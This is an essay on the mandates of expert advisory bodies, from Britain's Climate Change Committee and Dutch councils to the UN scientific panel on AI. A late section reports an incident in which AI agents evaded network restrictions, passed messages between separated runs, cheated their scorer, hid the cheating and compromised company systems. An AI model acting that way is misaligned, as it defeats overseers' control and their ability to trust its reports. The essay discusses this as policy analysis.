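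These studies weaken the claim that voters do not want prevention, but they leave much of the electoral argument unrefuted. A politician gains little from a flood barrier that voters never hear about, even if they would value it, and gains even less by assuming that they would not care. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, tells officials who expect voters to punish such spending, "you are wrong." He adds that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain what it will prevent. A government can explain the spending by itself, but it needs its opponents to agree before both parties support it.

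### The Climate Change Committee

Britain has used legislation to make long-term climate advice harder to ignore. The Climate Change Act 2008, which passed with the support of all the main parties, required the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80 per cent below 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Parliament replaced this with a target of net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as is still emitted.

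A 2050 target alone would put little pressure on a minister who expects to leave office within a few years. The UK's Climate Change Act therefore also requires carbon budgets, which limit the country's total emissions over five-year periods. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years before it begins. The sixth, which covers 2033 to 2037, became law in 2021, when at least two general elections were due before it started.

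The act created the Climate Change Committee to advise on these budgets. The British government and the devolved governments appoint its chair and five to eight other members. Ministers must obtain the committee's advice before setting a budget, so they cannot avoid the subject by not asking about it, as the sponsors of most British advisory bodies can. If they set a budget at a different level from the one the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons. They must also prepare policies for meeting the budgets and reply to the committee's annual progress report by mid-October.

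These duties helped the advice survive a dispute inside the government in 2011. The Treasury and the business department resisted the committee's proposed budget for 2023 to 2027, fearing the cost to industry. The cabinet accepted the proposal but promised to review it in 2014, and the review left it unchanged. Labour, coalition and Conservative governments set the first six budgets at the levels the committee recommended.

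Britain met the first three budgets, which ran to the end of 2022, and by 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. The committee's contribution is hard to judge from these results, because the financial crisis and the pandemic reduced emissions. Much of the long-term fall came from closing coal-fired power stations, which European rules and a carbon tax also encouraged.

Studies of the committee's influence give more direct evidence, though mostly about political debate. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan of the London School of Economics interviewed people involved in climate policy and examined how MPs used the committee's work. In papers published in 2021, they concluded that politicians from different parties treated the committee as a trusted source and that the act had helped keep climate change on the political agenda. However, many interviewees had worked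 within the system, and politicians can quote the committee without changing policy.

Ministers still choose how to meet the budgets. In September 2023, with an election due within sixteen months, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, saying he wanted to spare families unnecessary costs. The act did not require that particular ban. The committee warned that his changes would make future targets harder to meet, but it had no power to stop them.

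The courts can sometimes do more. In 2022 and again in 2024, after challenges by campaigners, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to produce new ones. The judges could enforce the duty to prepare adequate policies, but could not choose the policies.

The same act sets looser duties on preparing for the effects of climate change, such as floods and heatwaves. Every five years ministers must assess the risks and then publish a programme, but they choose its objectives and there is no equivalent of a carbon budget. The committee also advises on this work, and in 2023 it called the previous ten years a "lost decade" for it. Campaigners challenged the government's programme in court and lost.

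The contrast between cutting emissions and preparing for floods and heat suggests that governments are more likely to act on expert advice when the law sets a numerical target and a deadline. But the two tasks also differ in difficulty. A government can cut emissions substantially by replacing a limited number of power stations, while preparing for floods and heat involves homes, hospitals, railways and farms across the country.

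### Whether legal commitments can outlast elections

In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, pledged to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won the next election. She accepted that climate change was real but argued that the act had added costs and red tape without reducing global emissions. She wanted energy policy to put cheap and reliable supplies first. Theresa May, who was prime minister when Parliament adopted the net zero target, called the pledge a catastrophic mistake.

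Repealing the Climate Change Act 2008 would remove both the government's duty to set carbon budgets and the legal basis of the Climate Change Committee. The act cannot prevent its own repeal, because one British Parliament cannot stop a later one from changing the law. The act survived several changes of government partly because the main parties agreed on it, and its budgets became less secure once one of them stopped supporting it.

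A pledge can have effects even if the party never carries it out. A company deciding whether to build a wind farm or a heat pump factory must consider whether the policies its investment depends on will last for decades. Its doubts resemble those of the Americans whom Jacobs and Matthews asked about pensions. A carbon budget may reassure investors less than a dedicated fund would, because it commits the government to a result without setting aside money to achieve it.

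There is also a democratic case for leaving repeal possible. Voters bear the costs of climate policy, and a government that could permanently bind its successors would take a decision away from them. Ministers still have to win a vote in Parliament to repeal the act, so they cannot change course quietly. A legal basis protects other advisory bodies in the same way.

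## Whether advisers should choose their own questions

If voters can change climate policy by electing a government that repeals the Climate Change Act, they might also expect the ministers they elect to decide what official experts study. Many of the cases so far show what can go wrong when ministers control the questions, but some people defend that control on principle.

### The democratic case for letting governments ask

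Defenders of ministerial control argue that experts should not choose which decisions a government has to face, because they will not have to answer for those decisions. A minister has to defend a decision in Parliament and may lose office over it, while an expert who picks the wrong subject goes back to a university job.

They also argue that choosing a question is part of deciding policy. A committee that investigates the harm done by alcohol puts alcohol on the agenda, and the officials who reply to its report have less time for other work. Unlike the committee's members, the minister was elected, partly for a list of priorities. If experts with strong views could choose their own subjects, they could keep reviving a cause that voters had rejected.

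Defenders of letting ministers set the questions argue that taxpayers fund the secretariats and much of the research, so they should get advice that someone can use. A department knows which law it is about to change and when the minister has to decide, while outsiders may write an excellent report after ministers have already made the decision. Defenders add that ministerial control would not silence anyone, because universities, national academies, journalists and opposition MPs can study whatever ministers ignore.

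Lord Rothschild, a zoologist who had co-ordinated research at the oil company Shell, put the argument about usefulness bluntly in 1971. He headed the think tank that served the prime minister, Edward Heath, and the government had asked him how it should manage its research. His rule for applied research (research with a practical aim) was that the customer should specify the work and pay for it, while the contractor "does it (if he can)" (quoted in Parker, 2016, *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D*).

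Under this customer–contractor principle, government departments would be the customers. Rothschild thought that even distinguished scientists "cannot be so well qualified to decide what the needs of the nation are" as the people responsible for meeting those needs. He proposed moving money to departments from three of the research councils that fund British science. The agricultural council would lose 77 per cent of its grant, the environmental council 50 per cent and the medical council 25 per cent. The government accepted the principle in 1972 but cut the transfers by about 30 per cent.

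Rothschild was writing about research contracts, but the same reasoning would make a minister the customer for advice. The usual slogan for that relationship is that experts should be "on tap, not on top", meaning available to the minister but not in charge. The Irish writer George William Russell used a version of it in 1910, though people often credit Winston Churchill.

### Objections to the democratic case

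Ministers can be held accountable for a decision without having chosen every question that informed it. The head of Britain's National Audit Office decides which spending programmes to examine, and MPs question officials about what the auditors found. By law, the auditors may not question the merits of the policy. An advisory body could work the same way, choosing its subjects and leaving decisions to ministers. The UK government's Principles would allow this. Under them, advisers should respect the government's mandate to make decisions, but the choice of subjects is not reserved for ministers.

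The argument from responsibility also depends on ministers accepting that responsibility. Hugh Pennington, a bacteriologist who chaired a public inquiry into an outbreak of E. coli, writes that governments also use scientists to "depoliticise" their actions, by giving "the science" as the reason for a policy (Pennington, in *Scientists*). Voters can judge a minister who openly rejects a warning, but they seldom find out that a question was never asked.

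It is harder to dispute that choosing a question is part of deciding. In the cancer test example, a minister could get a yes or a no by choosing what to ask. But this is also a reason to worry about giving one side complete control, because a minister who picks every question can settle a matter before Parliament or the public knows there was a choice to make.

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). Suppose a minister is deciding whether to ban a pesticide that may harm bees. A "pure scientist" publishes research on bees and takes no interest in the decision. A "science arbiter" answers the minister's factual questions, such as what dose kills a bee. An "issue advocate" argues for one option, such as a ban. An "honest broker" sets out the alternatives, including other pesticides, different crops and leaving the rules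 alone.

The democratic case fits the science arbiter, who waits for a question and answers it. Pielke thought this role worked best when people broadly agreed on their aims and the science was fairly certain. When people disagreed and the science was uncertain, he preferred honest brokers, who widen or clarify the minister's options and leave the decision to the minister. An honest broker needs some freedom to go beyond the wording of a request. That freedom can also lead to advocacy, as it did when James Franck's group chose its own question about the atomic bomb and recommended a policy.

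Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and government, doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the role of advisers from that of the officials they advise. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she examined the committees that advised American agencies on chemicals, food and medicines. She found that committees and agencies negotiated over which matters were scientific, how much evidence was enough and which uncertainties mattered. Advice held up best when they had settled these questions in a way that both they and outside critics could accept.

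If Jasanoff is right, a minister cannot simply order advice as a customer orders a product, because the experts have to help work out what the minister is asking for. Her account is equally a problem for people who want scientists to choose their own questions, since a committee that does so still has to make partly political decisions about whose harm counts and how much proof to demand.

Being useful may not be enough for advice to affect decisions. David Cash, William Clark and colleagues studied efforts to bring science into decisions about farming, fisheries, water and other resources. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they argued that scientific information is more likely to influence what people do if they see it as relevant, credible and legitimate. Information is relevant if it bears on a decision someone has to make, credible if the evidence is sound, and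 legitimate if the people who produced it dealt fairly with everyone's values and interests.

Cash and his colleagues also found that improving one of these qualities often damages another. A request from a department helps make advice relevant. But if farmers or campaigners think officials chose the question to get a convenient answer, they may not regard the advice as legitimate, however good the evidence. A body that avoids officials altogether may keep its reputation for independence but produce advice nobody can use.

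The dispute that led to Rothschild's report shows a further problem with relying on the customer. In the 1960s the agriculture ministry complained that the Agricultural Research Council ignored farmers' needs. Parker, who later worked as a government scientist at the ministry, points out that both sides wanted to produce more food. By the late 1970s and the 1980s, Britain was producing too much, and the ministry needed research on conservation and land management instead. The ministry, as the customer, had not foreseen what the country would need. The scientists had shared its aim, so leaving the choice to them might have made little difference.

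Parker also thinks that the reforms made it harder for the government to get advice, because managing contracts left its own scientists less time for analysis, and researchers concentrated on fulfilling their contracts instead of talking to the people who would use the research. His evidence is largely his own experience in two departments. The health department's experience of the reforms was short, because the government returned the transferred money to the Medical Research Council in 1981 (Davies, 2018, *Rothschild reversed*).

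### What members of British committees reported

British scientific advisory committees mostly follow the "on tap" maxim, according to *Politicians in white coats?* (2018). The paper reports a 2015 survey on whether the committees gave scientific advice, bargained over policy, or lent authority to policies that ministers had already chosen. Replies came from 338 members of 46 committees, a response rate of 60 per cent.

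Few members described political pressure on their discussions. Among the scientists, 15 per cent agreed that their advice had to take account of what was politically feasible, and 73 per cent disagreed. Only 13 per cent of members thought their secretariat was neutral less than half the time. Fourteen per cent said that civil servants had a significant effect on decisions more than half the time, and 37 per cent said they never did. One member wrote that officials skilfully steered the group away from conclusions that would trouble the government, while another found the secretariat influential but neutral.

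Some 85 per cent of members also said that the government followed their committee's advice more than half the time, and 46 per cent said that it always or nearly always did. The most influential committees tended to do the narrowest work. Among scientists whose committees dealt mainly with specific cases, 56 per cent said that the government always followed the advice, compared with 33 per cent of those whose committees handled no such cases.

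The survey also asked where committees' agendas came from. The researchers accepted that government may dominate them, as the "on tap" model would predict. But members who named government as a main source were no less likely than others to say that exploratory, "blue skies" advice was a major part of their work, and members who named the committee itself were no more likely to say so. Only those who named another advisory body or public body differed, and they were fewer than one in five members. Giving members more say over the agenda may therefore not be enough to make a committee look further ahead.

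These results are stronger evidence against the claim that officials routinely manipulate committees than against the worry that important questions go unasked. Members can discuss a question freely without noticing that it leaves out the most important option. Members were also describing their own conduct, which people tend to see favourably. Much of the committees' work was routine, such as advice on human reactions to veterinary medicines, so the survey is a poor guide to a crisis in which advisers try to guess what a prime minister will accept.

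Some committees had disappeared by the time of the survey. The researchers could not rule out that the "on tap" model appeared to work well partly because governments had reorganised or abandoned the committees where it failed.

### The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution

Britain's main experiment with letting official advisers choose their own questions lasted from 1970 to 2011. Harold Wilson's government created the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution with an unusually wide mandate that included "the future possibilities of danger to the environment". Its part-time members, who numbered 14 in 2006, came from several sciences and other backgrounds and normally chose their own topics. In *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*, Lawton, Owens and Eddy (2006) count 28 reports up to that summer and only three occasions when ministers had directed the choice of topic,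 most recently for a study of people living near sprayed fields.

John Lawton chaired the Commission and Susan Owens was a member, so this is an insiders' account, though it is candid about failures. The table shows what followed six of the reports.

| Report | Main recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1976 | No major expansion without a proven way to deal safely with highly radioactive waste | Ministers agreed to set up a standing body on energy and the environment |
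| Air pollution, 1976 | One system to control pollution of air, water and land | Too radical for the government of the day, but later adopted |
| Lead, 1983 | A move to lead-free petrol | The government reversed its policy |
| Transport, 1994 | An end to building roads to match forecasts of traffic | No government reply by 2006 |
| Energy, 2000 | A 60 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 | The cut became a goal of government policy |
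| Aviation, 2002 | Limits on the growth of airports and charges for climate damage | No government reply by 2006 |

The energy report is a clear case of a government accepting long-range advice. The Commission proposed the 60 per cent goal for half a century ahead, although no law then required ministers to set such a target. Ministers adopted the goal in 2003, and it was the starting point for the stricter target in the Climate Change Act.

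Two years after the energy report, the Commission warned that the growth of air travel could undermine that effort. It proposed restricting airport expansion and encouraging people to take trains for shorter journeys. In December 2003 the government instead published plans supporting new runways, including one at Stansted and, subject to conditions, one at Heathrow.

The same body wrote both reports on the same broad problem, so its freedom to choose subjects cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The outcomes probably differed because of what ministers would have had to do. A goal for 2050 required little of the government at first, while limits on airports would soon have affected airlines and people's holidays. Lawton and colleagues think environmental politics had become harder in general, as the problems shifted from what factories did to how people lived.

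A report could influence policy even if ministers did not respond to it. In 1998 a new government dropped the policy of building roads to meet predicted demand, which the Commission had attacked four years earlier. Owens concludes in her history of the Commission, which Fisher reviews in *The Enigma of Expertise*, that its ideas were "not always palatable to those in power" but could still be influential. This influence is hard to measure because other people were usually arguing for the same change. For example, campaigners had pressed for lead-free petrol for more than a year before the Commission recommended it.

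The members consulted the public about what to study. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's *Royal Commission invites comments on topics for future study* (2009) announced a study of how changes in Britain's population would affect the environment, a subject that Lawton said seemed to have received little attention. It also asked the public what the Commission should examine next. That gives citizens a small part in choosing the questions, but it does not let them elect the people who choose.

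In June 2008 the government promised to keep supporting the Commission. Independent consultants had found a continuing need for it, and Defra, which paid its budget of about £1 million a year, called its reports "highly influential" (Defra, 2008). Two years later, after a change of government, Defra announced that it would abolish the Commission.

The new ministers' main reason for closing the Commission was that the government could now get environmental advice elsewhere. According to the statement from Defra (2010), few organisations could give such advice when the Commission began. By 2010 many could, including the Royal Society, the research councils and the government's own foresight programme. The statement also described the closure as part of wider plans to reduce public spending and make public bodies more accountable. In the same statement, the environment secretary withdrew funding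 from a second body, the Sustainable Development Commission, because she was "not willing simply to delegate this responsibility to an external body".

She was right that expertise on the environment had become far easier to find, which is good evidence that outsiders can raise neglected subjects. But of the alternatives she named, the foresight programme worked inside government, the research councils mainly funded science, and ministers had no general duty to answer the Royal Society. The government had aimed to reply to the Commission within nine to twelve months, a minister told MPs (Hansard, 1996). Closing the Commission removed a body that could choose an awkward subject and normally expect an answer.

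### Two Dutch councils that may advise unasked

The Netherlands has kept official bodies that can choose their own questions. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) advises on long-term issues that cut across departments. It is meant to complement daily policymaking, which "often focuses on immediate problems", according to WRR's *Task and position*. A special Act protects its independence. The council sets its own work programme and decides when to publish, and the government must respond publicly in a memorandum to parliament, according to WRR's *About us*.

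In 2017, for example, the council argued that many Dutch policies expected too much of people under stress, who might understand a tax form and still fail to fill it in on time. The cabinet accepted much of the argument, and officials now have a test for whether citizens can cope with a new rule. No single department would have had an obvious reason to ask about this, because the problem arose in tax, debt, health and education policy.

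A body with a legal right to choose its own questions may not always look far ahead. The WRR now treats the long term as only one of several criteria for selecting topics. Since the early 2000s it has also aimed more of its work at the wider public, which may win it readers but gives it another reason to prefer subjects people already care about.

The Health Council of the Netherlands works more closely with ministers. Government departments request most of its advice, according to its strategy to 2030 (Gezondheidsraad, 2024). It expects to publish about two unrequested reports a year, on matters of great importance that deserve attention in health policy. Its warnings about the environment or medical ethics are usually unrequested. It also plans to add unrequested points to requested advice more often, which is less conspicuous than publishing a separate report. For example, a committee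 asked about a vaccine might also warn that the planned programme would miss poorer families.

An outside evaluation suggests that these freedoms have not deprived the Health Council of its influence. In *Evaluatie van de Gezondheidsraad*, Derksen, Bensing and colleagues (2017) concluded that the Council had great authority and a large effect on policy and society, mainly because it was independent and relied on research. But the Council does most of its work on request, so its success is weaker evidence about the work it initiates itself.

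A broader Dutch study, *Spelen met doorwerking* (Universiteit van Tilburg and Berenschot, 2004), found that officials were less enthusiastic about advice they had not requested. In interviews, they often described such reports as unwelcome guests. The researchers sampled 79 reports that advisory councils had published between 2001 and 2003, and knew of only five that were unrequested. The minister responsible for the advisory system had told parliament that councils should offer unrequested reports sparingly, given the primacy of politics, and that these would get less attention than requested ones.

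The two kinds of advice were less distinct than these numbers make them look, because advice that began with a council's experts could be recorded as an answer to a government's question. A council sometimes asked a department whether it would like advice on a subject, then drafted the department's letter requesting it. Officials could also adopt a council's idea as their own.

A request for advice did not always mean that a department wanted to know something. One official admitted that a motion in parliament had left the department with a subject it did not know how to handle, so it passed the problem to an advisory council. When the report arrived, nobody was keen to deal with it, and the cabinet never responded. This counts against the assumption that departments will use the advice they request.

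Universiteit van Tilburg and Berenschot also warned against the mixture the Health Council now favours. One report in the sample included comments on some politically sensitive matters that had little to do with its task. An official said those comments had damaged the whole report, including the part the department had wanted. The Health Council's additions may be safer if they stay close to the question, as the warning about poorer families would.

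Parliament, as well as ministers, can exercise democratic control over the questions. The Dutch parliament has the right to request advice, but the researchers found it hardly ever did. Many members did not know they could, and others found the procedure complicated or the wait too long. Opposition members have more reason than ministers to ask about problems the government has neglected, so this right could meet part of the democratic objection if members used it.

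### The American academies' climate review

In August 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine began a review of climate science that no agency had requested. The Environmental Protection Agency had just proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases, citing the Climate Working Group's draft report. Federal agencies pay for much of the academies' work, but the academies paid for this review themselves, so they did not need an agency to agree to the subject.

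A committee led by Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, examined what scientists had learned since 2009. It reported in September, before the agency stopped accepting public comments, and concluded that the original finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it was now stronger. Its speed answers the common complaint that unrequested advice arrives too late. The academies didn't need inside knowledge to report in time, because the agency had published the date of its decision.

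The review also drew a charge of bias before it appeared, when James Comer, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' oversight committee, opened an inquiry into the academies and accused them of trying to undermine the administration's policy. A body that chooses its own question can't point to an official who asked for the work, so it has to explain why it picked that subject at that moment, and its critics can treat the choice as a political act. The academies faced the trade-off that Cash and his colleagues described, because choosing a highly relevant question made their legitimacy easier to attack.

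The agency withdrew the finding anyway, relying mainly on an argument about its powers under the Clean Air Act, which a review of the science could not settle. The academies had put their evidence on the public record, where judges and later governments could use it, but they could not make the agency decide on scientific grounds.

The case supports the defenders' claim that independent institutions can raise a subject against a government's wishes. The academies could do this because they had their own money, a long-established reputation and access to experts who would work quickly. A small committee that depends on its department for staff and information could not easily do the same.

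### What advisers gain and lose by choosing

Advisers who choose their own questions can take up a subject that belongs to no department, or one that a department would rather avoid. They can also start before there is a decision to make, when a warning can still affect how an industry develops. The Royal Commission began to study nanoparticles and other new materials in 2006, when companies were promising large benefits from these materials and governments had written few rules for them.

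When advisers choose their own questions, there may be no official waiting for the answer. An official who requests advice usually has a decision to make and may have to explain what happened to the advice. Experts working alone may also miss what a department already knows. A Dutch official complained about a supposedly new recommendation that the department had considered and rejected two years before. Regular contact with officials would prevent such mistakes, but too much could give the advisers the same assumptions as the department.

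Experts also have blind spots, and letting them choose their own questions does not correct these. A committee of biologists will tend to choose biological questions. The Scottish Covid-19 group, for instance, could advise unasked but had no specialist in health economics or ethics. A minister who answers to the whole electorate may notice a problem that specialists overlook.

It is difficult to establish whether governments heed unrequested advice less. The Dutch officials thought they do, and their reasons are plausible, but five reports are too few for a useful comparison. A larger sample would still be hard to interpret, because experts are most likely to volunteer advice on subjects that ministers do not want to discuss.

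Unrequested advice can seem less effective than requested advice just because it suits the government's plans less often. Suppose a government acts on 70 per cent of the advice that suits its plans and 20 per cent of the advice that does not, whoever chose the question. If 80 per cent of requested reports suit its plans, it will act on 60 per cent of all requested reports. If only 30 per cent of unrequested reports suit its plans, it will act on 35 per cent of all unrequested reports. A fair test would compare requested and unrequested reports that were equally unwelcome, and neither the Dutch nor the British evidence allows that comparison.

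The Dutch researchers judged that advice had most effect in the middle two years of a four-year term, after new ministers had settled in and before the next campaign. Experts who choose their own subjects can plan for this more easily than those who have to wait for a request. But even late advice can be useful. The Dutch health ministry imposed strict controls on legionella, a dangerous bacterium found in water systems, before the Health Council had reported on it. The ministry later withdrew some of the controls, partly because of what the council had found.

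A duty to reply can make up for some of the attention that unrequested advice loses. The Dutch government has to answer the WRR whether or not it wanted the report, while British ministers could leave the Royal Commission's work on aviation unanswered for years. The duty means that someone in the department has to read the report and give a reason in public, but the government keeps its right to decide because a reply does not commit a minister to act.

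Most people who work with advisory bodies seem to want a mixture of requested and self-chosen questions. One Dutch official thought that about 80 per cent of a strategic council's output should serve current policy, and Chris Whitty proposed the same division for British committees. Both figures are rules of thumb, and a committee with a full list of requests would need protected time to devote even the remaining fifth of its work to its own questions.

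## The mandates of scientific panels on AI

The United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in August 2025. The panel can publish on subjects of its own choice, as the two Dutch councils can, but no government has to reply to it. Governments have also commissioned an international report on AI safety, set up a European panel to support regulators, and created institutes that run their own tests of AI systems. These bodies draw on much of the same research, but their mandates differ widely.

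### How governments wrote the UN panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly set out the panel's mandate in a four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and produce one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", as the climate panel's reports must be. They may add thematic briefs on single subjects when they see a need. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. Its two co-chairs also brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

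The resolution excludes military AI, and negotiators tightened that exclusion over successive drafts. A June 2025 draft (UN, 2025) applied the word "non-military" only to the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had promised the panel. In a draft of 24 June, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. A draft of 17 July limited the panel's own activities to the non-military domain, and the Assembly adopted that wording.

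Governments also disagreed about their own influence over the panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes the negotiations, in which he represented 134 developing countries. These countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, governments adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to write its working rules. This disagreement gave the AI panel's members some of their freedom, since in the climate panel a meeting of all member governments decides such rules.

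More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country or employer. Minkara (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly then voted to appoint them for a term that runs until February 2029. The vote in February 2026 was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the United States had let the resolution that set the panel's mandate pass without a vote six months earlier. Two American scientists still sit on the panel, because members do not represent their countries.

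UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work, and neither the UN nor governments approve its findings. The UN can still influence the panel through its funding and mandate. The resolution provides no new UN money and invites donations from governments, foundations and companies, which the UN must make public. The Assembly may also decide at a review in 2027 whether to continue the panel's mandate. The panel's first full report is due that year, so its members may have to give governments unwelcome findings shortly before those governments decide on the panel's future.

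### The preliminary report of July 2026

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published a report on 1 July. They called it preliminary because they had had only four months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) sorted its findings into seven fields:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
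- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance

The panel chose these fields itself, and they are much broader than safety. For example, the report covers machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One system translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including employment. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The members thought different national institutions could produce different outcomes from the same technology. They also could not say how far AI helps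 people outside governments to make biological weapons, or whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to economic growth.

The most important gap for the panel's readers is in the evidence on governance. The members counted more than 40 kinds of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary promises by companies, and found little evidence about which of them work. A government choosing between them would learn from the report which instruments exist, but little about their likely effects.

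The mandate excluded autonomous weapons and every other military use of AI. The panel could consider the risk that criminals or terrorists would use AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but it treated the same use by armed forces as outside its mandate. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a system that finds weaknesses in software is equally useful to thieves and armies.

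The ban on prescribing policy proved less strict. The members wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to cover more of the world's languages and cultures. They also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI companies, governments and scientists. Neither statement is unreasonable, but the first is close to a recommendation and the second favours the organisation that created the panel, which shows how easily a description of options turns into advice.

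Some governments wanted more advice than the mandate allows. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the Assembly two weeks before the report was published. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records the questions. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". The European Union asked how the panel would tell governments that the evidence called for action "without overstepping its mandate". Ressa warned that 40 people who have to agree will move towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

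### The first brief on a subject the panel chose

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used its power to choose a subject. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examined an incident at the American company OpenAI, which had been training and testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) on cybersecurity. Between May and July the agents got around restrictions on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated the system that scored them and tried to hide the cheating. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, no person directed the individual steps.

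The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel's members were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. They reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and other fields, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments, but did not recommend any.

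The choice of subject drew criticism, as the American academies' climate review had. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the panel had picked this incident first and treated it as a problem of agents. They argued that the system did what its makers had built it to do, since harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. In their view, the brief moved blame from the company to the model and concentrated on technical remedies when corporate liability law already gave grounds for action.

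The brief did discuss liability. It described civil lawsuits as an established way to make those responsible pay, but noted that it is difficult to prove what caused a loss and what counts as reasonable care. The objection is therefore that it put more emphasis on why the agents broke the rules, which leads to training methods, than on who should have prevented it, which leads to the company's managers. The ban on prescribing policy did not force this emphasis, because members can explain how liability works without recommending it. The emphasis may reflect the members' own interests, since Bengio had warned about losing control of AI for years before he became co-chair.

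### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is older than the UN panel. In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support it. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated advisers who comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what goes into it.

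The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, and not software built for a single purpose, such as reading X-rays. It describes capabilities, risks and ways of reducing the risks, but does not recommend policies. The first full edition, in January 2025, had sections on the environment, privacy and copyright as well as on misuse and loss of control. The second, in February 2026, concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems. Narrowing the scope did not require a new resolution, because governments had never defined it in as much detail as the UN panel's.

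The authors also found a year too long to wait, so they published two short updates in October and November 2025, the first on new capabilities and their implications for risk and the second on safeguards. At a session on the second edition in February 2026, Bengio named agents that run for long periods with access to passwords and the internet as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The OpenAI incident, which began about three months later, exposed a danger that had already been identified and reported.

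### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a scientific panel a much narrower job, but the panel's work has stronger consequences. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, selects up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. They help the Commission's AI Office evaluate models and decide which pose "systemic risks", the act's term for dangers large enough to affect the whole EU. The act does not apply to military, defence or national security uses.

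The panel does most of this work on request, but it can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative. It may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for stricter regulation. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market.

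The Commission does not have to do any of this, so the panel still only advises. But the panel's warning goes to an official with the power to act on it and a legal duty to enforce the rules. The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident, by contrast, went to 193 governments, none of which had a particular responsibility to respond.

### The AI Security Institute and American advice

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science department and employs its own researchers, so it is not an advisory committee. It tests advanced models, often before their release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Ministers founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons,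 carry out cyberattacks and commit fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech. He said it would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

Kyle presented this as a sharper focus rather than a change in the work, and the institute has continued its research on loss of control. An institute with limited staff has good reason to study what few others can, and Britain has separate regulators for discrimination and data protection. Critics pointed out that biased systems were already harming people who applied for jobs or benefits. The minister could remove a subject from the institute's remit without a vote in Parliament because no law defines that remit.

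Four months later, in June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks now include testing for dangers to national security, assessing foreign AI systems, and opposing what the government sees as burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The last task is a policy aim, which fits poorly with scientific assessment.

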